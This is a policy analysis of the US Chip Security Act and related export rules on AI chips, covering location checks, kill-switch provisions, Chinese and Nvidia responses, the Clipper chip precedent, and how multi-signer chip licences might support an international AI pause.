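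Licensing records can't replace a register either. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of approved exports to China. They covered 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, while companies had asked to send 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It was unclear how many of the approved chips had arrived. A licence records permission to ship, so someone has to check separately what was shipped and where it went next.

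The June text gives foreign governments very little role. Commerce would have to propose flexible arrangements for countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, and would consult the Secretary of State. It would not have to share the data or the decisions with anyone outside the United States.

### How far the kill-switch clause goes

The June text ends its requirements with six "rules of construction", which are instructions on how to read a law. They begin "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", and five of the items that follow bear on a pause:

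- require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity
- mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware
- apply the requirements to a firm that only fabricates chips, such as TSMC
- limit any other enforcement power that Commerce or another department has
- apply the requirements to chips in the United States

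A periodic licence clearly belongs under the first item, since a chip that halts or slows to 1% of its speed has lost functionality. Region locking is a geofence. People who describe the bill as banning kill switches are right about the politics, because Congress is signalling that it does not want one.

Legally, though, the word "direct" means only that the bill doesn't oblige Commerce to require a kill switch. The bill doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one, which would take wording such as "The Secretary shall not require". The item on other enforcement powers also leaves Commerce free to use whatever authority it has elsewhere.

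BIS has a lot of authority outside the Chip Security Act. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, it cited its power under the 2018 statute to take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, if no law prohibits it. BIS can refuse an export licence or approve one with conditions. Requiring chips for a particular data centre to run firmware with an expiring licence would extend this practice a long way, but the Act's kill-switch clause would not prevent it. BIS could impose such a condition today, without the Act.

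A company could argue in court that Congress specifically mentioned kill switches and so never meant to let an agency put one in most of the AI chips sold abroad. That argument is reasonable, and a judge might accept it. But getting a hearing could be difficult, because the June text applies to these requirements the section of the 2018 statute that exempts export rules from most of the usual procedures for making and challenging regulations.

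### Could "enhanced" mechanisms include a licence?

The May 2025 text came closer to a chip-licensing system than the June 2026 text does. It would have required Commerce to study, within a year of enactment, "workload verification methods" (ways to check what a chip is computing) and methods of modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. Within two years of finishing the study, Commerce would have had to require whichever mechanisms it found appropriate. One obvious way to modify a smuggled chip's functionality is for BIS to withhold its firmware licence, so people who expected export enforcement to lead to chip licensing could have cited this passage.

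Both topics are gone from the June text, and the study's purposes are narrower. In 2025, one purpose was to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use, and another was to achieve any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce thought appropriate. The June 2026 version instead lists detecting illegal diversion, along with other purposes that include protecting US technology leadership and responding to industry feedback.

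The study must still examine "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use of the chips. An expiring licence is such a method, and a Secretary who found it appropriate "may" require it. The kill-switch clause only removes an obligation, so it doesn't obviously cancel this permission. One objection is that an enhancement has to improve the existing mechanisms, which are meant to show whether a chip has been diverted. A determined Secretary could probably still argue for the requirement, but would have little reason to, because attaching conditions to individual export licences would be quicker and wouldn't depend on a disputed clause.

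Neither route leads to Buterin's pause. Both would apply only to exported chips, so American data centres would keep running. Both would also naturally produce licences that each name a single chip, because the aim would be to stop smuggled ones. The item on chips in the United States adds little, because the requirements cover only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Commerce would need a different statute to reach chips that never left the United States.

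The item on hardware changes is narrower than the one on kill switches because it covers only location checks. It would not stop Commerce from studying tamper-resistant enclosures or separate security chips, or perhaps from requiring them later, provided they didn't hinder performance. An enclosure that trapped heat might well hinder it. The exemption for firms that only fabricate chips complicates the embedded off-switch, whose designer wants audits to catch an insider adding a back door during manufacturing. Commerce would have to make Nvidia responsible for any such audits and leave it to arrange them with TSMC.

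### What export licences already require

While Congress negotiated, BIS attached more conditions to exports through its own rules. Its January 2026 rule allows case-by-case approval of the H200 and similar chips for China only if the exporter makes a long list of certifications:

- The computing power exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same product.
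- The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, so that military users and other prohibited parties cannot rent the chips.
- The exporter has named any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips won't pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

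None of these conditions requires anything to be built into the chip or any recurring report on its use. The exporter supplies most of the information once, when it applies. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. That would allow follow-up checks, but BIS doesn't specify any.

The laboratory test is a modest precedent for a treaty, because an outside body with no financial stake in the sale opens a shipment and checks that the hardware matches its paperwork. The laboratory currently measures performance figures such as processing speed and memory bandwidth, and it could in principle check firmware too. But it must be headquartered and do its testing in the United States, and BIS can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, so another government would have no say in the results.

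The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, goes further in regulating how owners use chips after delivery. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses covered chips to supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked sites. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At peak speed, those chips would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

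Under the rule, a data centre that bought its chips for permitted work also needs a licence if it later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold. One that was already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or face future export restrictions. In effect, the United States now claims the power to decide whether an owner in another country may go on using a chip in a certain way after buying it. The rule provides the legal part of a device-specific licence but not the technical part. The chips in a data centre that ignores the rule keep running, although the data centre risks penalties and a cut in future supplies.

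The same rule comes closest to regular reporting. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as long as the exporter reports to BIS. According to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, the reports are monthly and the first cycle starts on 1 December 2026. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must report, so the rule creates paper records without changing the firmware.

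BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. That rule would have capped how much advanced computing power most countries could import, so it would have required counting compute country by country, as would a treaty on limits.

### Ten more staff

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee version, BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is about $2 million a year, or less than half a percent of the $450 million that the administration requested for BIS for fiscal 2027.

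The estimate also suggests that the budget analysts did not expect BIS to run a register or inspect data centres. The extra work they list is finishing the regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and writing reports to Congress. That fits the bill's text, which makes the register and inspections optional and leaves most of the checking to companies. If BIS decided to record every exported chip, ten people could hardly do it by hand, since the approvals for China alone would come to about 88,000 chips per person. They would need automatic reports from chipmakers, which again makes the chipmakers' own databases the most important part of the system.

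Companies would have to supply information on request even if they hold no export licence. The Budget Office expects them to have it readily available and estimates their total cost at less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate on business as expensive. This seems plausible for sales records, but less so if a reseller had to find out where its customers' customers had put the chips.

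More money wouldn't settle who directs the work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The episode might reflect a staff shortage at BIS, a disagreement about policy, or how much the White House cared about this rule. In any case, a foreign government deciding whether to trust a register at BIS would have to consider that security officials can direct the bureau.

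### Institutions a pause would need

A pause needs people and procedures as well as locks. The table sets out whether the June text would create each of them.

| Institution | What the June text provides | Does the bill create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Power to keep a record and demand the information for it | Only if Commerce chooses, and only for exported chips |
| Issuing service for periodic licences | Nothing | No |
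| Inspectors | On-site audits as one option among several | Perhaps a market for private auditors, but no inspectorate |
| Tamper reports | Power to make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering | Only if Commerce chooses |
| Study of how to defeat the mechanisms | Compulsory cost estimate, with annual updates for three years | Yes |

Under the 2025 text, a licence holder had to report once it had credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. Under the June text, Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. This requirement is optional, but it covers more cases, because a chip that stopped responding would eventually have to be reported. It would also suit a pause better, since inspectors would need to visit such chips.

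Audits might also help a future treaty body. If Commerce let many exporters choose them, accounting and security firms would train people to count servers and detect dummies, and the treaty body could later hire those firms. But demand for audits could be small if most large exporters chose instead to sign statements about their own data centres.

The Chip Security Act's clearest gap is that it gives nobody the job of deciding when a chip may run. It also doesn't specify who would operate the landmark servers for ping-based checks. The nearest existing body is BIS's licensing office, which would be the natural issuer of chip-by-chip export licences but an unlikely body to issue permissions under a pause that also bound the United States.

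Commerce would have to produce only one item on the list, knowledge about how to prevent tampering. Its study must examine how well various methods work, what they cost, how they affect performance and whether they introduce new weaknesses. It must also estimate what an adversary would have to spend to defeat them at scale. The report to Congress must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the most useful figures might stay secret. If they were published, other governments and the designers of off-switches would have an official estimate of the cost of unlocking thousands of chips, which Petrie could only guess at.

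## How chipmakers, Congress and China have responded

In spring 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to track chips after sale and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. On 15 May, Foster and seven other lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which kept the tracking but left the startup lock for later study, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

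The months since then are a reasonable test of the resistance argument. Chipmakers and foreign buyers were reacting to a modest requirement, but they could also read about the stronger one in the news.

### The H20 summons

China reacted first, over Nvidia's H20, a chip that no tracking rule covered. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a slower chip it could sell to China under the earlier export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for exploring location verification on advanced chips, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes.

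On 31 July, eight days after the plan came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data security regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives. It pointed out that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" as mature. It told the company to explain the risks and supply documents. Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 had any tracking functions, according to Tom's Hardware.

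The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function. It relied on Americans' statements about chips in general, so a modest first feature may not reassure foreign officials if they also consider what its sponsors want next. The week after the summons, a senior US official still spoke openly about the government's discussions of possible "software or physical changes" to chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

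Sales of the H20 collapsed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American ban. In the quarter that ended in October, with the ban lifted, it sold about $50 million worth. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Chinese officials treated two later chips differently, and the reasons that the press reported for their decisions changed too:

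| Chip | American position | Chinese response | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Sales allowed again from July 2025 | In August, officials urged firms to avoid it, especially for government work | Possible tracking and remote shutdown |
| RTX Pro 6000D, made for China | Sales allowed | In September, the cyberspace regulator told large technology firms to stop testing and ordering it | Chinese chips had become as good as those Nvidia could sell there |
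| H200 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | Customs officers first turned it away; later that month officials approved orders for about 400,000 from three large firms | A need for computing power, weighed against support for Chinese chipmakers |

Chinese officials seem to have found the security risk easier to tolerate in the H200, which their companies badly wanted, than in the H20. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and run firmware that only Nvidia can sign, so if fear of hidden controls had decided these cases, officials should have been equally wary of both. The big difference is that the H200 is between six and seven times as powerful by the measure BIS uses.

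A more charitable explanation is that officials judged the risk acceptable for private companies but not for government systems. Many governments treat foreign equipment that way. Despite the H200 approvals, Nvidia had still earned nothing from the chip in China by late February.

### Why China builds its own chips

China's effort to replace American chips began long before anyone proposed putting trackers in them. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made greater self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. The American export bans of October 2022 gave Chinese technology companies, most of which preferred Nvidia, a pressing reason to look for other suppliers. Huawei was making hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024, before the Chip Security Act was introduced. In 2025 Transformer reported Chinese plans to triple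 AI chip production in 2026.

Private buyers in China have shown little fear of hidden controls. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips supply about a third of the country's AI compute. Companies went to considerable trouble to get chips that contain the same kinds of keys, and accept the same signed firmware, as the ones their own government was warning them about. They may have reasoned that nobody can send commands to a chip they keep offline. Keeping a chip offline would not protect them against a periodic licence, so their willingness to buy current chips is weak evidence of how they would treat chips that needed a signature every week.

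Chinese diplomats have complained mostly about losing access to US chips. In July 2026, news broke that senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang accusing the United States of "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and of damaging supply chains. None of the remarks Chow quotes is about tracking.

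Some Chinese coverage of tracking is also fairly calm. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign cloud providers to use its location software. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) (roughly, "Nvidia acts: overseas customers must install GPU location tool"), a report carried by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explained in neutral terms that the software was neither a GPS device built into the chip nor a remote off-switch.

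Fear of hidden controls probably explains when China rebuffed the H20 and the official reason it gave. Industrial policy and the export bans better explain most of the rest of its response. The summons also served other purposes, since it came during trade negotiations and helped Chinese chipmakers. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how sincere it was.

China's regulator has now publicly named remote shutdown as a reason to distrust American chips. Although that complaint is convenient for China, it also makes a pause harder to negotiate. If diplomats proposed a treaty that put expiring licences in those chips, Chinese officials who supported it would have to explain why the function had become acceptable. Foster's original plan and the experts' remarks about remote shutdown caused at least as much of this difficulty as any tracking feature did.

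### Buyers outside China

Other importing governments have mostly accepted American conditions in return for chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship powerful American AI chips. In a joint trade statement that August, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States. The United States promised in turn to try to make exports easier. In November the Commerce Department approved large sales to the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements.

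These obligations apply to governments and companies and add nothing to the chip itself, so they are indirect evidence of how buyers would react to location checks. No importing government other than China's appears to have turned down American chips over tracking. But Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud providers still has no start date, and many buyers have not yet had to choose between accepting tracking and going without the chips.

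American pressure also limits foreign buyers' choice of suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. BIS had warned the week before that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. Buyers under such pressure may accept tracked American chips but resent them, and their orders wouldn't reflect that until a safer alternative appeared. Transformer describes the worry that a surveillance mandate could drive foreign customers to Huawei, but adds that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

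Supporters of tracking expect it to reduce this resentment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, the United States must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and that checks would allow more exports to trusted partners. The Gulf approvals partly support that argument, since buyers there got chips by accepting oversight. Southeast Asia's experience does not support it, because buyers there received checks and restrictions together. In November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Nvidia moved to make its tracking software compulsory for cloud providers in the region.

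Richard Rudometkin, the server-company executive, was glad to install the software but objects to the licence rule. He told Martin that he worries about "vilifying an entire region", and that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. If that attitude is common, buyers will judge tracking mainly by whether they get the promised access.

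Tom's Hardware warned in 2025 that if Washington required monitoring in chips, other regions might impose their own requirements. That might help a pause a little, because a pause would require some kind of control on Chinese chips too, and a government that had already ordered one for its own purposes would find it hard to call the idea illegitimate.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia at first denied the problem. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On 5 August, five days after the Chinese summons, the company published a statement in English and Chinese with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." According to Tom's Hardware, the statement described such mechanisms as permanent flaws and a gift to hackers. In Transformer's interpretation, Nvidia saw tracking and back doors as the same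 commercial problem, because both could make customers abroad trust it less.

The statement did leave room for location checks, because Nvidia distinguished hardware back doors from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature for finding a lost phone. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced four months later, was of the second kind because customers could decline it.

Nvidia kept playing down smuggling until autumn 2026. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion investigators had found was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provided a third of that computing power, although Nvidia was referring to proven cases and Epoch AI was trying to include undetected ones.

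Nvidia changed course in November, during a scandal. News reports said that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, and that US officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Those suspicions remain unproven. Huang resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 30 November Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement, a new chief compliance officer and a national security team. It also asked Congress to give the new limits on remote access to chips a firmer basis in law. Three days later Huang told senators that he did "regretfully" believe that people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

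Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, went from denying that its chips were being diverted to requiring location checks in about a year and a half. China's objections didn't prevent this, and pressure from Washington seems to have decided it. Nvidia has not softened its opposition to kill switches, but it has weakened its 2025 defense of location software, which was that the user controls it. Foreign cloud providers will soon have to install the software to keep buying from Nvidia.

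### What the trade associations won

The chip industry's trade associations fought the bill more openly than Nvidia did. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined TechNet and others in a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress passed any law. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The committee still approved the bill unanimously.

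Foster has since cast doubt on the last of those words. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

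Foster's account is plausible, though he has an interest in the bill as its sponsor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software for location checks is "technically feasible to develop", and mentions working prototypes on H100 chips. The association may have meant something different by "infeasible". It speaks for companies with less software than Nvidia, and a check that works in a demonstration might not work for millions of chips whose owners include smugglers. The association also demanded that the technology be validated at global scale before the law took effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the groups demanding this evidence oppose the deployment that would provide it.

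Industry pressure probably changed the bill but did not stop it. Rehman assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association was mainly responsible for the longer deadlines. The associations objected that many data centres have no outside network connection, and the current text lets such sites use audits or signed company statements instead. These concessions are sensible for an export law, but they give up the regular contact with outside servers that a pause could use. So far, American companies have done more to make the first step less useful than China has done to block it.

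Some opponents still want the chip measures out of the defence bill. In mid-November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence act that would not harm the AI chip industry. The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December has since made that position harder to defend in public. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

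### The Clipper chip

In an August 2025 statement, Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access fails. The Action Fund argues in its defence of the bill that the comparison is wrong.

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls, in April 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one with the national standards agency and one with the Treasury. Police with legal authority to tap a call could request both halves and combine them to listen. Splitting the key was supposed to prevent abuse, but it did little to calm critics because the same government held both halves. The encryption method was classified, so outsiders couldn't check it properly. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials hoped that large federal orders would make it a standard.

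In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the government's access. Each encrypted conversation began with a block of data that let police work out which key to request, and the receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless that block passed a 16-bit check. A random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then talk in a way the police could not decode. The encryption was sound but the part that enforced the rule was weak, and designers of chip licences face the same risk.

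Few people bought the device, and by 1996 the administration had given up on it. Officials then tried to get access to keys through export controls. From the end of 1996, companies could export somewhat stronger encryption for two years if they committed to building products that let the authorities recover a key. Some companies took the offer, but key recovery never became standard, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption. That offer is probably the closest precedent for CNAS's idea of rewarding chipmakers with market access if they build in security features. It supports the resistance argument, because officials followed an unpopular first attempt with a more flexible one, which also failed.

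A wiretap law from the same period had the opposite result. In October 1994 Congress required telephone companies to make their networks capable of being wiretapped, and the law is still in force. Carriers had to comply, and customers never saw the feature. Buyers could refuse the Clipper chip and use other encryption, some of it free, but telephone customers had no similar choice. AI chips are currently closer to the telephone case, because few sellers can match Nvidia. The wiretap law also gives some support to Nvidia's warning about hackers. In 2024 US agencies disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American carriers and copied information covered by court-ordered police requests.

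The Action Fund lists three differences between the Clipper chip and location checks. Location checks need only a software update, they can't read the data a chip is processing, and companies would run them openly instead of through a classified programme. All three could also be true of a periodic licence in firmware, so the Clipper comparison is a weaker objection to licences than Nvidia suggests. Owners would mainly worry that a licence could stop their chips from working, which the Clipper chip never did to telephones.

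### The promise that there is no kill switch

The Center for AI Safety is best known for a 2023 statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet its advocacy arm, the Action Fund, has promoted the Chip Security Act by saying that it would not create a way to stop AI chips. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against back doors, kill switches and spyware, agrees with it, and says the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". It also says that a chip with a location check would keep working normally even after someone moved it to another country, and that the bill does not mandate a specific technology.

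The bill's kill-switch clause does not go that far, but as a description of location checks the promise is accurate.

The promise arguably made the first step possible. Nvidia's most effective attack was about kill switches, and a bill that included Foster's original lock would have been an easy target. It would also have given Chinese officials a better case for their summons. Supporters gave up something they had little chance of getting in 2025, so the bill could attract members of Congress who dislike government control of private computers. But nobody knows how members would have voted without the promise, and the smuggling scandals may well have mattered more. Political Wire dated Scott's first public support for the chip bills to the day of Huang's hearing.

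On the other reading, opponents will quote the promise against the second step, which Foster is already planning. In the same November interview, he said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also reports. The Action Fund defines a kill switch as something that enables the remote deactivation of GPUs. Refusing to renew an expiring licence would have that effect, so the Action Fund would have to either oppose such a bill or explain why it had changed its mind. Nvidia and the Chinese government could both say they had predicted this.

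Promises about the limits of a system do not usually bind later lawmakers. From 1946 to 1972, American Social Security cards carried a notice that they were not for identification, yet banks, employers and government agencies increasingly used the number for that purpose. This history is one reason privacy campaigners distrust such promises.

The promise is probably a small obstacle to an American licensing law. A later Congress could say that circumstances had changed, and after a serious AI incident few people would care what an advocacy group had written in 2025 or 2026. The promise is a larger obstacle abroad, because a Chinese official weighing a pause treaty would see that American lawmakers had discussed a lock, dropped it, promised there would be none and then brought it back, all before the first law had passed. It might have been more candid to say that export law would never include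 a lock, and that any lock would need a separate agreement binding American chips as well.

How much Foster's plan would contribute to a pause depends on details he has not yet settled in public. In 2025 he talked about stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. His 2026 version checks the licence when a chip connects, and an owner might be able to avoid that by keeping a cluster offline. It is also unclear whether the licences would expire or apply to chips in American data centres. A law that covered those chips would take the country much closer to a pause than the Chip Security Act does.

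Hardware that can pause AI would also need different supporters. At the hearing, Hendrix records, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for reining in unlimited AI development. She also said that, whatever Americans thought about regulating AI, she had met nobody who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Scott agreed with her about China but described AI as a race that the United States had to win. "Sitting this race out is not an option," he said. Both senators can vote to track chips abroad, but Scott would have little reason to vote for a licence that could also switch off chips in the United States.

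## Whether one country's keys could become several countries' keys

Neither the US nor China would accept a lock on its own data centres if the other held the only key. Buterin's plan avoids this by requiring signatures from several international bodies from the start. The stepping-stone argument depends on later handing over a system built for American export enforcement, and some of that system's controls would be much harder to hand over than others.

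### Four places where control sits

| Kind of control | Who has it today | What the holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys that sign licences | Nobody, because AI chips don't yet need licences | Keep chips running or let them stop |
| Verification keys, the matching public keys stored in the chip | The chipmaker would choose them | Decide whose signatures count |
| Firmware signing key | The chipmaker | Change or remove the check, if the check is in firmware |
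| The chip's physical design | The chipmaker and the factory | Leave a hidden way past the check |

Most proposals for sharing control concern the first row. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments or international bodies refuse renewals, and they warn that forged licences would defeat the scheme unless the signers manage their keys securely. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign, so stealing one party's key wouldn't unlock anything. O'Gara and colleagues say multi-party licensing still needs technical research.

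Sharing the licence keys changes little if one American company still signs the firmware that checks the licences. Suppose Brazil, France and India hold the licence keys and every chip needs all three signatures each week. After an AI accident the three stop signing, but the US government wants one military laboratory to carry on. Nvidia signs a version of the firmware in which the check always passes, and the laboratory installs it. Its chips keep running while everyone else's stop. The three signers would struggle to find out, because Nvidia also owns the service that checks firmware versions.

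Nvidia might refuse to do this. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software, which only Apple could sign, to help the FBI get past the passcode protections on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case six weeks later after finding another way in. The courts never settled whether the government can force a company to sign code, so a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the lock could not count on a chipmaker to fight such an order or to win.

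The firmware key works better for unlocking chips than for locking them, because a laboratory that wants an exemption will install new firmware, but a data centre in Malaysia won't install a version that shuts it out. If regular updates were compulsory, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, the signer could also stop particular owners by writing an update that blocks their chip IDs.

Nvidia could not convincingly share the firmware key for chips it has already sold. It could split the secret key so that, say, three of five governments would have to cooperate to sign, but it could not prove that it had kept no complete copy. It could also release firmware that requires foreign signatures on every later version, but the permanent program that starts the chip checks only Nvidia's signature, so it would still accept a later version without that requirement. Chips sold under an export law in the next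 few years would therefore stay under one company's key until they wore out, unless their makers had planned for joint control. The register of chips and the landmark servers don't have this problem because a new operator can take them over.

### Building joint control into new chips

A new chip could require several signatures on its firmware from the moment it starts. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor, the small computer that supervises the AI chip, to accept an update only if enough pre-specified parties have approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, so Nvidia alone could approve a fix to the memory controls, while a change to the licence check would need foreign signatures. Petrie and Aarne also mention updates that change the rules for accepting later ones. These could admit a new treaty member, but one careless or coerced approval could also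 return the system to a single signer.

The embedded off-switch's verification keys are part of the chip's circuit pattern, and new firmware can't remove the check. Petrie prefers this to fuses, because someone writing the keys into fuses after manufacture could load the wrong ones, by mistake or on purpose. Every chip made from the same pattern would have the same keys, so nobody could quietly give one customer's chips a different set. Firmware might still carry licences to the security blocks, so a hostile update could stop a chip by blocking them, but it could not make a chip run without a valid licence.

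That leaves the design and the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from open projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, and seL4, a small operating-system core whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. Outsiders can check code and circuit logic after they are finished, but the sealed enclosure is harder to check because the science of physical protection is less mature. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another.

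Two blocs that can't work together could each build a complete guarantee processor to the same specification. Every signal would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would be useless unless the other had it too, and countries outside both blocs would only have to trust that the two had not colluded. Aarne and Petrie think the idea could still be viable if the second processor doubled the cost of the security parts from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%. But an ordinary fault in either processor would also lock the device, so reliability might be a bigger problem than price.

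Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory built the chips as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose manufacturing machines that need an international representative's authorization to make a different design, testing by parties other than the manufacturer, and close examination of about one finished device in a thousand. If an insider slips 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% for 100 altered chips and over 99.99% for 10,000. Sampling is good protection against someone who wants to equip a large training cluster, provided the examiners recognise the alteration, but poor protection against someone who needs only a handful of chips, for instance to extract a model that was supposed to stay on locked hardware.

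The political problems with inspection could be harder to solve than the statistical ones. Both sides would find it hard to accept Chinese officials stationed in TSMC's Taiwanese factories. International inspectors might be easier to accept, as they were for nuclear plants.

In a simpler arrangement, each side would sign the other's licences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions licences signed by a "counterparty" as an alternative to a regulator. If the United States signed for Chinese data centres and China for American ones, either could respond to a shutdown by shutting down the other's data centres. But both would have given a rival power over much of their economy, and third countries would have no say.

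Petrie and colleagues sketch how joint control might grow out of export enforcement. American rules would first require secure, verifiable hardware in certain data centres abroad. After a serious AI incident, governments would deploy the same system much more widely as a stopgap, and let the other side's experts study the design documents and source code and take apart sampled components. An international body would then design a replacement. In this scenario, nobody hands over the keys to the old system. The export hardware provides practice and a temporary system, which seems a more believable role for it than becoming the treaty system itself.

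### How many signers have to agree

Buterin's rule in *d/acc* requires all three signatures each week. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, perhaps from a broken machine or a cyberattack, and that these failures are independent. The chance that all three signatures arrive is then 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, in a given week and 0.9703^52, or about 21%, in all 52 weeks of a year. So there is about a 79% chance that every chip halts at least once in a year without any signer intending it.

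If any two of the three signatures are enough to keep the chips running, the chips halt only when at least two signers fail in the same week. If each signer independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the probability of a halt is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% a week and 1.5% a year. If one signature is enough, the chips halt only when all three signers fail in the same week.

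| Signatures needed | Chance of an accidental halt in a year | Signers who must refuse to cause a pause | Keys a thief needs to keep chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 79% | One | Three |
| Any two | 1.5% | Two | Two |
| Any one | 0.005% | Three | One |

The assumption that the signers fail independently is optimistic, because they might buy the same key-storage device or suffer the same attack. A shared fault that stopped all three in one week out of every thousand would by itself cause a 5% chance of a halt each year under every rule in the table.

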